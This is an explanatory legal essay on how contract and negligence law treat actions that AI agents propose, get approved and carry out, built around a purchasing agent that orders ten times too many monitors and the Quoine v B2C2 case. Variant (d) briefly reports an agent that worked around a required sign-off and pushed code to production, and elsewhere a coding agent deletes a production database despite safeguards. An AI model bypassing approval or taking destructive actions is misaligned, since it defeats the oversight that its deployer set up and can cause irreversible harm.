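# Proposed and executed actions of software agents: how the law treats each

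## What is the difference between an action an agent proposes and one it carries out?

A software agent is a program that chooses and takes steps towards a goal by calling tools or other systems. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, whereas an agent can send the email or place the order itself. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of lawyers, lists autonomy, planning and the ability to act through tools as the three features that matter for liability.

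Most agents cannot act on everything they generate, because their actions usually pass through other software, and sometimes a person too, before taking effect. A proposed action is a specific action that the agent has generated but that has not yet had any effect outside the control of the deployer, the person or organisation using the agent for its own purposes. An executed action has reached another party or changed an outside system. A blocked action is one that an automatic rule or a person's refusal stopped before it could do either.

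Few legal rules address this sequence directly, so courts will mostly have to apply older law to it. Most of the Singapore group thought contract and negligence law could handle many of the cases. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm summary, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers with government backing, reached much the same view of English law in July 2026. But an engineer would often disagree with those older rules about when something has happened.

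Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy 100 monitors at up to £200 each. A clerk must approve any order above £10,000, so even a correct order goes to the clerk if the monitors cost more than £100 each. The agent drafts an order for 1,000 monitors. At £200 each, the order would cost £200,000, but the company meant to spend £20,000 at most.

### From draft to effect

The order starts as a tool call, a structured text request in which the agent's language model names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here, the call is to place an order with a particular supplier for 1,000 monitors of a particular model. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, the language model can find and invoke tools on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The wrong number may have entered the process well before the tool call. *From Intent to Execution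 Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a request becomes an internal goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally a concrete operation with an amount and a recipient. That operation can differ materially from what the user asked for.

The permission layer, which is ordinary software, then checks the call before it runs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents six checks in its kit for building agents. Scripts called hooks run first and can deny the call. Then come deny rules, ask rules (which send the call on for confirmation), the session's general permission mode, and allow rules. If none of these decides whether the call may run, it goes to a callback, a function written by the developer that can ask a person to decide.

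Because of the order of the checks, a deny rule applies even in the mode that otherwise skips nearly all prompts, while a call that matches an allow rule never reaches the callback. If a developer put the clerk's approval in the callback but also listed the ordering tool as allowed, the approval step would never run.

At an approval step, the agent must wait for a person to approve or reject an action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a saved state. Once the application approves or rejects the pending call, the same run resumes from where it stopped. The wait can be long because the developer can store the state and resume it later. OpenAI also allows "a person or policy" to decide, so a logged approval does not prove that a person reviewed the call. If a person does review it, the developer decides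 what they see. Anthropic, for example, passes the pending call's parameters to the developer's code, which can display them. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not prescribe how the interaction should be designed.

After that the software dispatches the call. The request leaves the company's systems, the supplier's system receives it, and that system then acts on it, for example by booking the order or reserving stock. These steps are separate, so a request can leave without ever arriving. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which a control can still deny the action before it has an effect outside. They caution that whether every route to that effect passes through the boundary depends on the deployer's setup.

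The commit point is the moment after which the deployer can no longer prevent or undo the action on its own. It often coincides with dispatch, but a contract can move it. The Singapore group gave the example of a company whose staff review an agent's purchases only once a week, after they are made. Such a company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within the week. An order sent on Monday would then be an executed action that the company could still cancel on Friday.

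### Where the legal stages fall

Suppose the agent sends its order by email, writing, "We will buy 1,000 monitors of this model at £200 each." The engineer regards this action as finished because the tool ran, the email went out, and the log shows success.

The email that the engineer counts as an executed action is still a proposal to a contract lawyer. The lawyer would call it an offer, which is a proposal definite enough to accept and made with the intention of being bound if the other side agrees. Acceptance is the other side's agreement to those terms, and ordinarily there is no contract until it takes effect. The United Nations convention on international sales of goods, which covers many cross-border deals but not domestic English ones, also describes an offer as a proposal. Under its article 14, reprinted in *The CISG* (2015), an offer is a "proposal for concluding a contract", addressed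 to specific persons, that identifies the goods and fixes the quantity and price or a way of determining them.

Under article 15 of the convention, an offer takes effect when it reaches the other party, and the sender can withdraw it if the withdrawal arrives before the offer or at the same time. After that, the sender can still revoke the offer until the other party has dispatched an acceptance, under article 16, set out in CISG-online's *Art. 16 CISG*. The sender cannot revoke the offer if it indicates that it is irrevocable, for example by fixing a time for acceptance, or if the other party reasonably relied on it as irrevocable and acted on that reliance.

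These rules suit letters fairly well, because a buyer who has posted the wrong order can telephone before it arrives. The CISG Advisory Council (2003), a group of scholars who publish opinions on the convention, takes an electronic message to "reach" someone when it enters their server, which leaves seconds or less to withdraw an order sent by email. If the supplier's software accepts orders automatically, the time for revocation may be just as short. The law still allows both, but a company that discovers the extra 900 monitors the next morning is probably too late to do either.

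Domestic English law requires more than offer and acceptance for a contract. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* lists agreement, consideration (something given in exchange), certainty and completeness, an intention to create legal relations, and any formalities that apply. None of these requirements corresponds to a stage in the software either.

Reading a file produces the opposite mismatch. Suppose that before drafting anything, the purchasing agent opens a folder of quotes that rival suppliers gave the company in confidence, to work out a fair price. It sends no order, and many permission systems would have let it read the folder without a prompt. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on tool labels, suggests that a read-only tool from a trusted server might run automatically, while a destructive one gets a confirmation step. Anthropic's kit lets file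 reads inside the agent's working directories run without any rule. In its "plan mode", the agent explores the files and writes a plan, and edits to the files are held for review.

Those defaults make sense for preventing damage. OpenAI likewise recommends human review before "side effects" such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. Reading has no side effects in the programmer's sense, because it leaves every file unchanged. But a duty of confidence concerns who has seen the information and where it has gone. When an agent runs on a hosted model, the text it reads usually travels to the servers of a provider, the company that builds or supplies the agent. A&O Shearman reports that the UK taskforce considers a professional likely to be negligent if they put a client's confidential information into an AI system that does not adequately protect it. That negligence would not depend on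 whether anyone carried out the agent's plan.

Some engineers treat reading data as risky when combined with other abilities. The Model Context Protocol post quotes a proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out, so that the software never allows all three along a single compromised path. Under that scheme, an early read affects what the agent may do later, but the read itself still would not need a person's approval.

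### Four events that matter in law

Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and any liability must fall on a human or an organisation. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, starts from this rule and worries about "liability gaps", cases in which an AI system does harm and nobody is liable. The Commission also points out that such gaps are not new, since plenty of harm that people cause leads to no liability.

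The rule also makes the word "agent" misleading. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. The program that orders monitors is not an agent in this sense. The Singapore group briefly discussed whether agency rules might still make a deployer answerable for what its software does, then chose to focus on contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs).

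In these fields, liability usually depends more on access to information, communication to another party, reliance by that party, and harm than on whether a tool call "executed", which is seldom decisive.

Accessing confidential information can be a breach even if the information never leaves the organization, although outsiders often have difficulty detecting the breach.

Communication includes the emailed offer and any false statement an agent makes to a customer. The law needs a rule of attribution to determine whose action a machine's output counts as. The UK taskforce thinks a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. Attribution may still not be enough to establish liability. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes and sends false statements to investors without a human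 checking them first. The relevant offence requires that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. The Commission thinks either could be hard to prove, even though the messages were sent and investors may have bought because of them.

That purchase is an example of reliance, in which someone changes their position because of what they received. A supplier that turns away another customer to keep 1,000 monitors in stock has relied on the order. Under article 16 of the sales convention, reliance can remove the sender's right to revoke. Reliance can also give the recipient of a careless statement a claim for compensation.

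Harm can lead to two kinds of liability, negligence and strict liability. A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty to take reasonable care, fail to take it, and so cause foreseeable loss. Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness, so a person who behaved reasonably can still be liable, as Interface's policy brief on AI agents, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), explains. In English law, strict liability for AI is mostly limited to physical products containing AI that kill, injure or damage private property. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, extending strict liability to defective AI systems that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026.

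The four events can occur in a different order, and some may not occur at all. The Singapore paper mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, causing harm without sending anyone a message. An action can also be irreversible without giving any outsider a claim, as when an agent permanently wipes its own deployer's archive and nobody else has rights in the data.

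### Five ways the monitor order can go

The draft for 1,000 monitors can end in several ways. In the last variant below, the agent gets the quantity right, but something else goes wrong.

- **(a) A spending limit stops the draft.** The supplier never hears of it, so there is no communication and nothing for the supplier to rely on. Whatever the agent read while preparing the order, it has still read.
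- **(b) The clerk rejects it.** From the supplier's side this is identical to (a). Inside the company, a person now knows that the agent tried to buy ten times too many monitors.
- **(c) The clerk approves it without noticing.** The supplier receives a clear offer for 1,000, perhaps with no sign that the buyer wanted 100, and the company's own records show a human yes.
- **(d) The order goes out with no approval, and the supplier's system accepts.** A badly placed allow rule could cause this. So could the agent itself: one member of the Singapore group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed sign-off from a head of engineering who was off work in another time zone. It found a workaround and pushed the fix into production. In the monitor case, no person on either side sees the figure before the acceptance is on its way.
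- **(e) The clerk approves a correct order, but the price changes before it is sent.** Say the clerk approves 100 monitors at £180, and by dispatch the price is £195. The total has risen from £18,000 to £19,500, which is within the company's instructions, but the clerk never saw that figure. Wu and colleagues warn of exactly this, an approval that covers an earlier version of the action and not the final one. Unless the system ties each approval to one exact action, the log will simply show an approved order.

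## When does a message written by software bind the business that uses it?

Suppose the purchasing agent sends its order for 1,000 monitors without approval, and the supplier's software accepts it a second later. Nobody at either company has seen the number. Under both American statutes and United Nations texts, a contract can still form without a human reader. The buyer's position depends on whether the message reached the supplier, whether it was an offer, and whether the law treats it as the buyer's message.

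### Contracts that nobody reads

Courts dealt with contracts made through machines long before AI agents existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. No employee has to know that a particular driver has arrived.

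The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted. Its section 14 covers automated transactions, and Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version. Under this section, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, for example when a salesperson clicks a button that they are free not to click, with reason to know that the click will make the software complete the deal. Other applicable law determines the contract's terms.

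The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that independently starts actions or responds to records, without an individual reviewing them. Such a program is not a legal agent. The law firm Proskauer thinks current AI tools arguably fit the definition. The Act applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a supplier that takes orders by software would find it hard to deny that it had agreed.

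The federal E-SIGN Act similarly provides that a contract does not lose its effect merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but it expressly requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The federal wording may matter more in New York, the one state without UETA, because its statute does not mention electronic agents.

The 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts applies to business contracts between parties in different countries. Its article 12 deals with contracts that automated systems make with each other or with a person. A court may not deny such a contract validity or enforceability solely because no person reviewed or intervened in each of the systems' individual actions or the resulting contract.

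UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has since published it with a Guide to Enactment (UNCITRAL 2025). Article 2 covers the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts, including generating messages that amount to an offer, acceptance, modification or termination. Other laws that regulate such systems, such as consumer protection law, still apply. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid or unenforceable merely because no human reviewed it or intervened. The same rule applies to each separate action, so a supplier could not ignore a notice fixing the delivery date just because software generated and sent it.

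A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. When UNCITRAL adopted the newer text, the 2005 Convention was in force in 18 states, including Singapore, and more than 30 states had enacted its main provisions. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template statute meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the recent UNCITRAL texts, including the one on automated contracting.

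The UN rules remove only one objection to a contract, namely that no human took part. A supplier relying on them must still show an offer, an acceptance and whatever else the applicable contract law requires. UETA is more direct, providing that electronic agents can form a contract, but it also leaves the rest of contract law unchanged.

### The output and the steps behind it

An agent may read dozens of quotes, compare prices, revise a plan and prepare several tool calls before it sends an order. The Model Law applies to "actions", and the Guide explains that an action is an operation "on which a party may wish to rely in contracting". An action is ordinarily an output. In its remarks on unexpected actions, the Guide distinguishes that output from the "individual operations carried out by the system".

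The supplier can rely on an email ordering 1,000 monitors, but not on the agent's internal plan to buy them or a tool call waiting in the clerk's queue, because it never sees either. An action does not have to consist of words. UNCITRAL gives the example of a connected device that operates a valve for a pipeline delivery.

The Model Law avoids the words "decision" and "autonomous" because its drafters thought they would suggest that the system had a will of its own. In their view, the system generates the outcome of a decision-making process that somebody else has deployed. A company that tells its supplier "the agent decided to buy 1,000, we didn't" will therefore get no help from the Model Law's wording.

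Adding an approval step does not take the agent outside the Model Law. The definition covers systems that can act without "necessary" human review, and UNCITRAL explains that the drafters included that word so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system. UETA instead defines an automated transaction as one in which no individual reviews the acts or records of at least one party. If the clerk reviews the company's order and the supplier's software accepts it without human review, the transaction still qualifies. If people review it on both sides, section 14 no longer applies, but UETA's general rule on electronic records still prevents anyone from rejecting the contract just because it is electronic.

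### Whose message is it?

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, if the parties' framework contract, or the rules of a platform they both use, sets a procedure for attributing messages, that procedure governs. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

UNCITRAL wants courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors may include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself, who benefited, the nature and purpose of the contract, and trade usages or practices between the parties. The person need not know about each step the system took, and a court need not determine that person's actual state of mind.

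The company clearly used the agent to order the monitors, since it deployed the agent, set its spending limit and would receive the goods. The provider may have generated the text on its own servers, but running a system for others does not determine who used it to place this order.

A consumer shopping app is a harder case, because the user might type one sentence while the developer sets nearly all the parameters and takes a commission from a preferred shop. Under the official comment to UETA, the intention needed for an automated contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this seems to assume the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing, and a developer could build a tool that puts the developer's interests first. The user probably still counts as the buyer, since they used the app to buy something. Article 7 leaves open any claim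 the user might have against the developer.

Attribution settles only whose message it was. Lawyers also use the word for the separate question of whether a message came from the person whose name is on it. The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce deals with that question, but article 7 of the newer law does not, so article 7 would not resolve a dispute over whether a thief had placed the order through the company's account.

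Attribution also does not determine who has to pay. UNCITRAL describes it as ordinarily a preliminary step towards applying the rules on liability. Article 7 also prevents the company from disowning the order solely because the outcome was unexpected. Even if the company proved that no employee ever wanted 1,000 monitors, the offer would still be its own. Whether it can escape the resulting contract depends on other rules, including the law of mistake, the Model Law's optional article 8 and section 10 of UETA.

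### When a proposal starts to matter

According to UNCITRAL, contracts come from expressions of will that the parties communicate to each other. The supplier never received the draft that the spending limit stopped, so it has no offer to accept.

The Model Law covers "generating" data messages, and its definition of a data message includes information that is merely stored, such as a saved draft. But the message must also constitute an action in connection with a contract, and identifying the company as the source of an unseen draft does not make the draft an offer.

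If the spending limit applied only to the ordering tool, the agent could still have emailed the supplier an hour before the blocked order to say, "We'll take 1,000 at £200, formal order to follow." Depending on the rest of the exchange, that email could itself be an offer, and blocking the later order would not withdraw it.

#### Sending and receiving

Under article 10 of the 2005 Convention, a message is dispatched when it leaves an information system controlled by the sender or by whoever sent it on the sender's behalf. It is received when the addressee becomes able to retrieve it at an electronic address they have designated. The Convention presumes that the addressee can retrieve the message as soon as it reaches that address, whether or not anyone opens it.

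A message sent to an address that the recipient has not designated is received only when the recipient also becomes aware that it was sent there. If an agent sends an order to an old sales address it found on a website, it may have dispatched the order without the supplier having legally received it.

Some messages never leave the sender's system, as when the purchasing company runs a portal where suppliers log in to collect orders. Article 10 then treats the message as dispatched when it is received, meaning when the supplier can retrieve it. An order with the status "awaiting approval" has therefore not been dispatched if suppliers cannot open it. If they can, the company should make clear on the order itself that it is not yet an offer, because a status visible only to its own staff would not tell suppliers this.

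#### Invitations and offers

Businesses often publish prices without meaning to sell unlimited stock to everyone who replies. Article 11 of the Convention therefore treats a proposal that is generally accessible, and not addressed to specific parties, as an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly indicates that the party making it intends to be bound if someone accepts. The rule also covers proposals made through websites with interactive ordering.

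If the supplier lists monitors on an ordinary web shop, the listing is normally an invitation and the agent's order is the offer. If the agent instead writes to one supplier, whether it has made an offer depends more on what the message says. "We will buy 1,000 at £200 each" is an offer, while "What would you charge for 1,000?" is only a request for one. A language model may phrase its emails differently each time, so a company that wants its agent only to collect quotes would be sensible to use fixed wording for those messages.

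#### Taking an offer back

The UN sales convention lets the company withdraw or revoke an order for a time, but a single phrase in the agent's message can take away the right to revoke.

If the agent writes that the order is firm until Friday, the sales convention will normally hold the company to it. English law generally lets the company revoke the order unless the supplier gave something in return for the promise. In the United States, section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code can make a merchant's signed written assurance binding for up to three months, even if the supplier gave nothing in return. A developer who has the agent add "valid until Friday" as a courtesy could be removing the company's main chance to correct an error.

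Under the sales convention, a supplier's acceptance takes effect when it reaches the buyer. An automatic reply such as "We have received your order" may only acknowledge the order without accepting it, and FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, notes that a merchant might not accept until it fulfils or ships the order. The buyer would then have longer to revoke the order, even if its own software had already marked the purchase as complete.

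### Making approval a condition

The clerk's £10,000 threshold is an internal rule, so a supplier that has never heard of it has no reason to wait for the clerk's approval. If the company wants the approval step to matter to the supplier, it needs to tell the supplier about it, preferably in a contract.

The Model Law permits two companies to agree that nothing from a software agent binds anyone until a person approves it. UNCITRAL's Guide explains that article 5 leaves other grounds for denying legal effect in place, and gives the example of a contractual requirement that a person take part in an action. The Guide contains no sample clause, so the drafter has to work from ordinary contract law.

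"All orders are subject to human approval" is too brief to be clear. It could mean that no contract exists until somebody approves the order, or that a contract exists immediately but need not be performed until somebody approves. In the second case, the company might face a dispute over whether it had a proper reason to refuse.

The English High Court dealt with this ambiguity in *Nautica Marine v Trafigura* (2020), a dispute over a ship charter that was "subject to" suppliers' approval. The court held that there was no contract. It considered such wording more likely to prevent a contract from forming if the condition involves one party's own personal or commercial judgement. A clerk's approval of a purchase seems to fit that description, but a company would do better to state in the clause whether a contract can exist before approval than to leave the question to a court.

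A more useful clause would provide that a message from the agent is neither an offer nor an acceptance until a person in a named role approves it. It would specify how the supplier can recognise approval, such as by a confirmation from a particular address, and tie the approval to an exact quantity, price and set of terms. The order would lapse if no confirmation arrived by a deadline. FBT Gibbons similarly recommends that businesses choose in advance which single event counts as assent, and build the system to match. Otherwise the supplier might argue that the agent's click was assent, while the company argues that assent required a clerk's approval, which never happened.

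The supplier also has to receive the clause in time. A notice in the agent's email can work, because an offer normally requires an intention to be bound on acceptance, and the notice disclaims that intention. The supplier's ordering interface may have no field for such a notice, and the supplier's terms may treat every order as binding. For orders placed that way, the two companies need to have agreed on the clause beforehand.

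Even a carefully drafted clause can lose its effect if the parties ignore it. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), a draft contract for packaging machinery provided that it would not take effect until both sides had signed and exchanged copies. They never did, but they went ahead with the work. The UK Supreme Court held that the parties had waived the requirement by their conduct and had a contract. A supplier could make the same argument against a company that keeps accepting and paying for unconfirmed orders.

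### The order that skipped the clerk

Suppose there is no such clause, and a misplaced allow rule lets the order for 1,000 monitors bypass the clerk. The order reaches the supplier's designated address, and the supplier's system sends back a clear acceptance before anyone notices.

Under section 14 of UETA, it does not matter that no individual reviewed the exchange. Article 12 of the Convention and article 5 of the Model Law would give the same result where they apply. Article 7 of the Model Law would attribute the order to the company that used the agent. If the ordinary requirements for a contract are met, the starting position is that the company has agreed to buy all 1,000 monitors.

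The company may still have arguments based on mistake or on apparent authority, which is the power to bind another person because of how things look to an outsider. But the failure of its approval step does not by itself undo the contract. If the parties had agreed to an approval clause, and no conduct had waived it, the supplier would have had no offer to accept.

A contract can also exist without anyone being sure of its terms. FBT Gibbons imagines a procurement agent that places a routine order through a direct software connection after the supplier has changed its limits on liability. No person reviewed the new wording. The firm argues that a standing instruction to buy office supplies may show broad permission to buy without showing agreement to every term that comes with a purchase. The problem grows as the agent gets more freedom to choose between sellers or substitutes. The firm advises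 saving the terms in force at execution and keeping separate log entries for the user's instructions, the system's own inferences, the merchant's terms and the agent's acceptance.

### How settled is this?

The AI company Anthropic has warned investors that it is unclear whether, and when, an AI agent's actions could create "binding legal obligations on behalf of the user or deploying enterprise". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning from a 2 November amendment to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its planned share sale. The registration statement itself is dated 26 October 2026.

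Companies write risk factors broadly, so this is weak evidence that courts will refuse to enforce agents' contracts. Doubt about whether software can ever bind its user is also hard to reconcile with section 14 of UETA. Doubt about when it does so is more reasonable. UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", but they acknowledge that more autonomous agents may be developed. Proskauer asks whether some future tool's actions might properly count as the product of its own intent. If so, the reasoning behind the comment would no longer apply.

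Blycha and colleagues go much further, arguing that existing legal infrastructure cannot manage agents that deal across organisations. They propose a registration system of their own, and much of their case concerns how to prove who authorised an agent and who answers for the harm it causes. Those problems are serious, but a court that struggled with them could still have little trouble finding a contract in a clear exchange of orders and acceptances.

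The rules are least developed on intention. Parts of contract law depend on what a party meant or knew, but a company may have had no particular intention about an order its software composed. UNCITRAL's working group considered a provision on this, and one suggestion was to look for the user's state of mind in how the system was designed and the circumstances in which somebody put it into operation. The drafters left the provision out because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and judges will have to identify the relevant factors in each case.

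## Who bears the loss when an automated offer or order is a mistake?

A business that uses an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. UNCITRAL starts from this principle in the Guide to its Model Law, and ordinary contract law usually has the same result, because courts hold people to what they appear to have agreed. If the purchasing agent orders 1,000 monitors instead of 100 and the supplier accepts, the company owes £200,000 unless an exception applies.

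There is a decent argument that the company should bear the loss, because it chose the agent, wrote its instructions and misplaced the allow rule, and the supplier had no control over any of that. The company may then try to recover the money from the provider, but whether it would succeed is much less certain. IMDA's working group left open who should bear a loss when everyone who built and used an agent took sensible precautions and the agent still did something nobody foresaw.

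### Mistakes that only one side makes

Common law courts rarely let a buyer out of a contract because the buyer alone made a mistake. The mistake must be about a term of the contract, and the seller must have known about it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The court reasoned that the trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being promised old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that the trainer thought the oats were old.

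In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website listed a S$3,854 laser printer at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them before the seller noticed. The court found that each buyer knew the price was wrong, so the contracts were void.

Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known of the mistake, but only if it also behaved unconscionably. English courts probably cannot do this. American law is, on paper, more generous to the mistaken party. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* summarises the rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential statement of American case law. A party can avoid a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake materially hurts it, and it did not bear the risk of that mistake. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or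 enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

### Quoine v B2C2

Most of these rules depend on what somebody knew at the time, but software often makes contracts when nobody is watching. The leading case on that problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, continually placing buy and sell orders so that other people had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program read prices from other exchanges and generated those orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped producing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No warning appeared because the setting that triggered warnings was off.

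Over the next six days other traders used up the remaining orders. By 19 April so few were left that the exchange's software wrongly treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had also run short of market data. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for that situation. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

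The two systems made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check to stop itself from selling more bitcoin than a customer had.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of the customers' mistake.

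Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. Both sides' trading programs had done what their programmers built them to do. The judges thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. That put the customers in much the same legal position as the trainer with the oats.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case there had been a relevant mistake. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the judges asked whether Boonen, who wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The relevant period ran from the programming to the moment of contract,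 so a firm that learned of a fault during that time and left its program running to profit from it would also fail the test.

Boonen had done nothing like that. He included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he did not know the Quoter was broken. His email came after the contracts, so it fell outside the relevant period. The judges added that it did not read like the reaction of someone who had planned for this.

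The majority also refused to consider what the parties would have agreed if they had met in person. The traders had chosen to deal through software and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the common law rule on mistake did not fit, but he would have set the trades aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a fundamental error. B2C2's own email showed that this test was met. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought the majority's approach made the defence almost impossible, because Boonen would have had to know in advance that only a mistake could ever lead to a trade at his price.

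Mance put weight on the fact that the exchange could reverse the trades without harming any outsider or taking anything from B2C2 except its windfall. This might not have stayed true for long, because B2C2's software had already sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal.

### Software that nobody can predict

The majority's test makes some sense for a deterministic program, because a court can learn something about the contracts a rule produces from the author's reasons for writing it. The test suits a language model badly, because nobody at the company or the provider wrote a line of code that turns a request for 100 monitors into an order for 1,000, and the same request might produce the right order on the next run.

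Suppose the supplier also uses a language model, which accepts an obviously mistaken order. The people who trained the model have never heard of either company, and the supplier's staff only told it to accept profitable orders. None of them knew about the mistake or set out to exploit one, so the supplier would nearly always win under the majority's test. The supplier might win even if the model had written in its log that the order was probably a typing error. It is an open question whether a court would treat that log entry as the supplier's knowledge.

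One part of the test does carry over. The majority considered what the person running the program learned, as well as what its author knew. If a supplier discovers that its agent regularly profits from customers' mistakes and keeps running it, the agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse.

Mance's test works better for unpredictable software because it concerns the transaction and ignores the code. But it requires a benchmark for judging the transaction, and many business deals have no public price. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so anyone there could see at once that 10 bitcoin for one ether was absurd. The test also reduces certainty somewhat, since a supplier with an accepted order could later find that a court might undo it.

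The majority framed its test for deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have a mind of its own. A Singapore court deciding a case about a language model could therefore adopt an approach closer to the dissent's without contradicting the decision.

American courts would probably spend more time on whether the user bore the risk. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are already so well known for departing from instructions that customers accept the risk just by using them. If courts decide that customers do, the law of mistake will help very few people who use agents.

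### Article 8 of the Model Law

Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law contains an exception that applies to both predictable and unpredictable systems. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier cannot rely on an order placed by the company's agent if, in light of all the circumstances, the company could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

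To decide whether the first condition is met, a court would consider what the company could reasonably have expected of this particular order when the agent placed it. The company's actual expectations would not settle the question. Relevant factors include the nature and purpose of the contract, the type of transaction, trade usage and the parties' past dealings. Information the company had about how its system works may also count, although UNCITRAL accepts that users might not understand it.

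One description of an unexpected action during the drafting was one that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known. An order for ten times the intended quantity seems to qualify. The supplier's best argument is that providers routinely warn users that their models make mistakes, so a company that lets an agent order without approval should expect a bad order eventually. I don't expect that argument to succeed in every case, because UNCITRAL aimed the article mainly at AI systems, and unpredictability is one of their distinguishing features.

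The condition about the supplier's knowledge is easier to meet than the common law rule. It is met if the supplier knew of the mistake or if a reasonable person in the supplier's situation ought to have known, and the supplier need not have behaved unconscionably. The Guide does not specify the time at which this knowledge is judged. If the supplier's software accepted the order before any employee saw it, a court would have to decide whether to assume that the reasonable person had seen the order. The judges in *Quoine* split over a similar problem.

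If both conditions hold, the company can deny that there is a contract. In other cases, the article could keep an unexpected term out of a contract or defeat a claim that an unexpected message breached one. The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as surprising output from systems that work as designed.

Article 8 is optional, so it appears in square brackets. The drafters generally thought that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with basic concepts of national law, but some thought that certain countries would find one useful. Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same substantive law whatever the medium. A company whose software agent ordered 1,000 monitors by mistake could use article 8 as well as the ordinary law of mistake, but it would have only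 the ordinary law if a clerk made the same order by telephone.

### Would the supplier have known?

In variant (d), the agent orders 1,000 monitors without approval and the supplier's system accepts. The price is normal and some customers do buy 1,000 monitors, so the order does not look absurd in the way the trades in *Quoine* did.

The result probably depends on what the supplier knew about this customer. If the company is a new customer and the supplier often handles orders of that size, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the company would probably lose under article 8 and under both tests from *Quoine*.

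Now suppose that the company has bought from this supplier for years and has never ordered more than 40 monitors, and that its agent asked for a quote for 100 the day before the order. A salesperson who read the order would probably have telephoned to check. The company has a good argument under article 8, and also under Mance's test if a reasonable supplier would have seen a plain error and not just an unusually large sale. It would still probably lose under the majority's test, because whoever set up the supplier's system did not believe, when setting it up, that large orders are only ever placed by mistake.

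The company has one argument that the customers in *Quoine* lacked. The programs in that case worked as their makers intended, whereas the purchasing agent departed from its instructions. The company can therefore more easily argue that it was mistaken about a term of the contract, the quantity. A court could reply that the company's real mistake was to assume that its agent would work.

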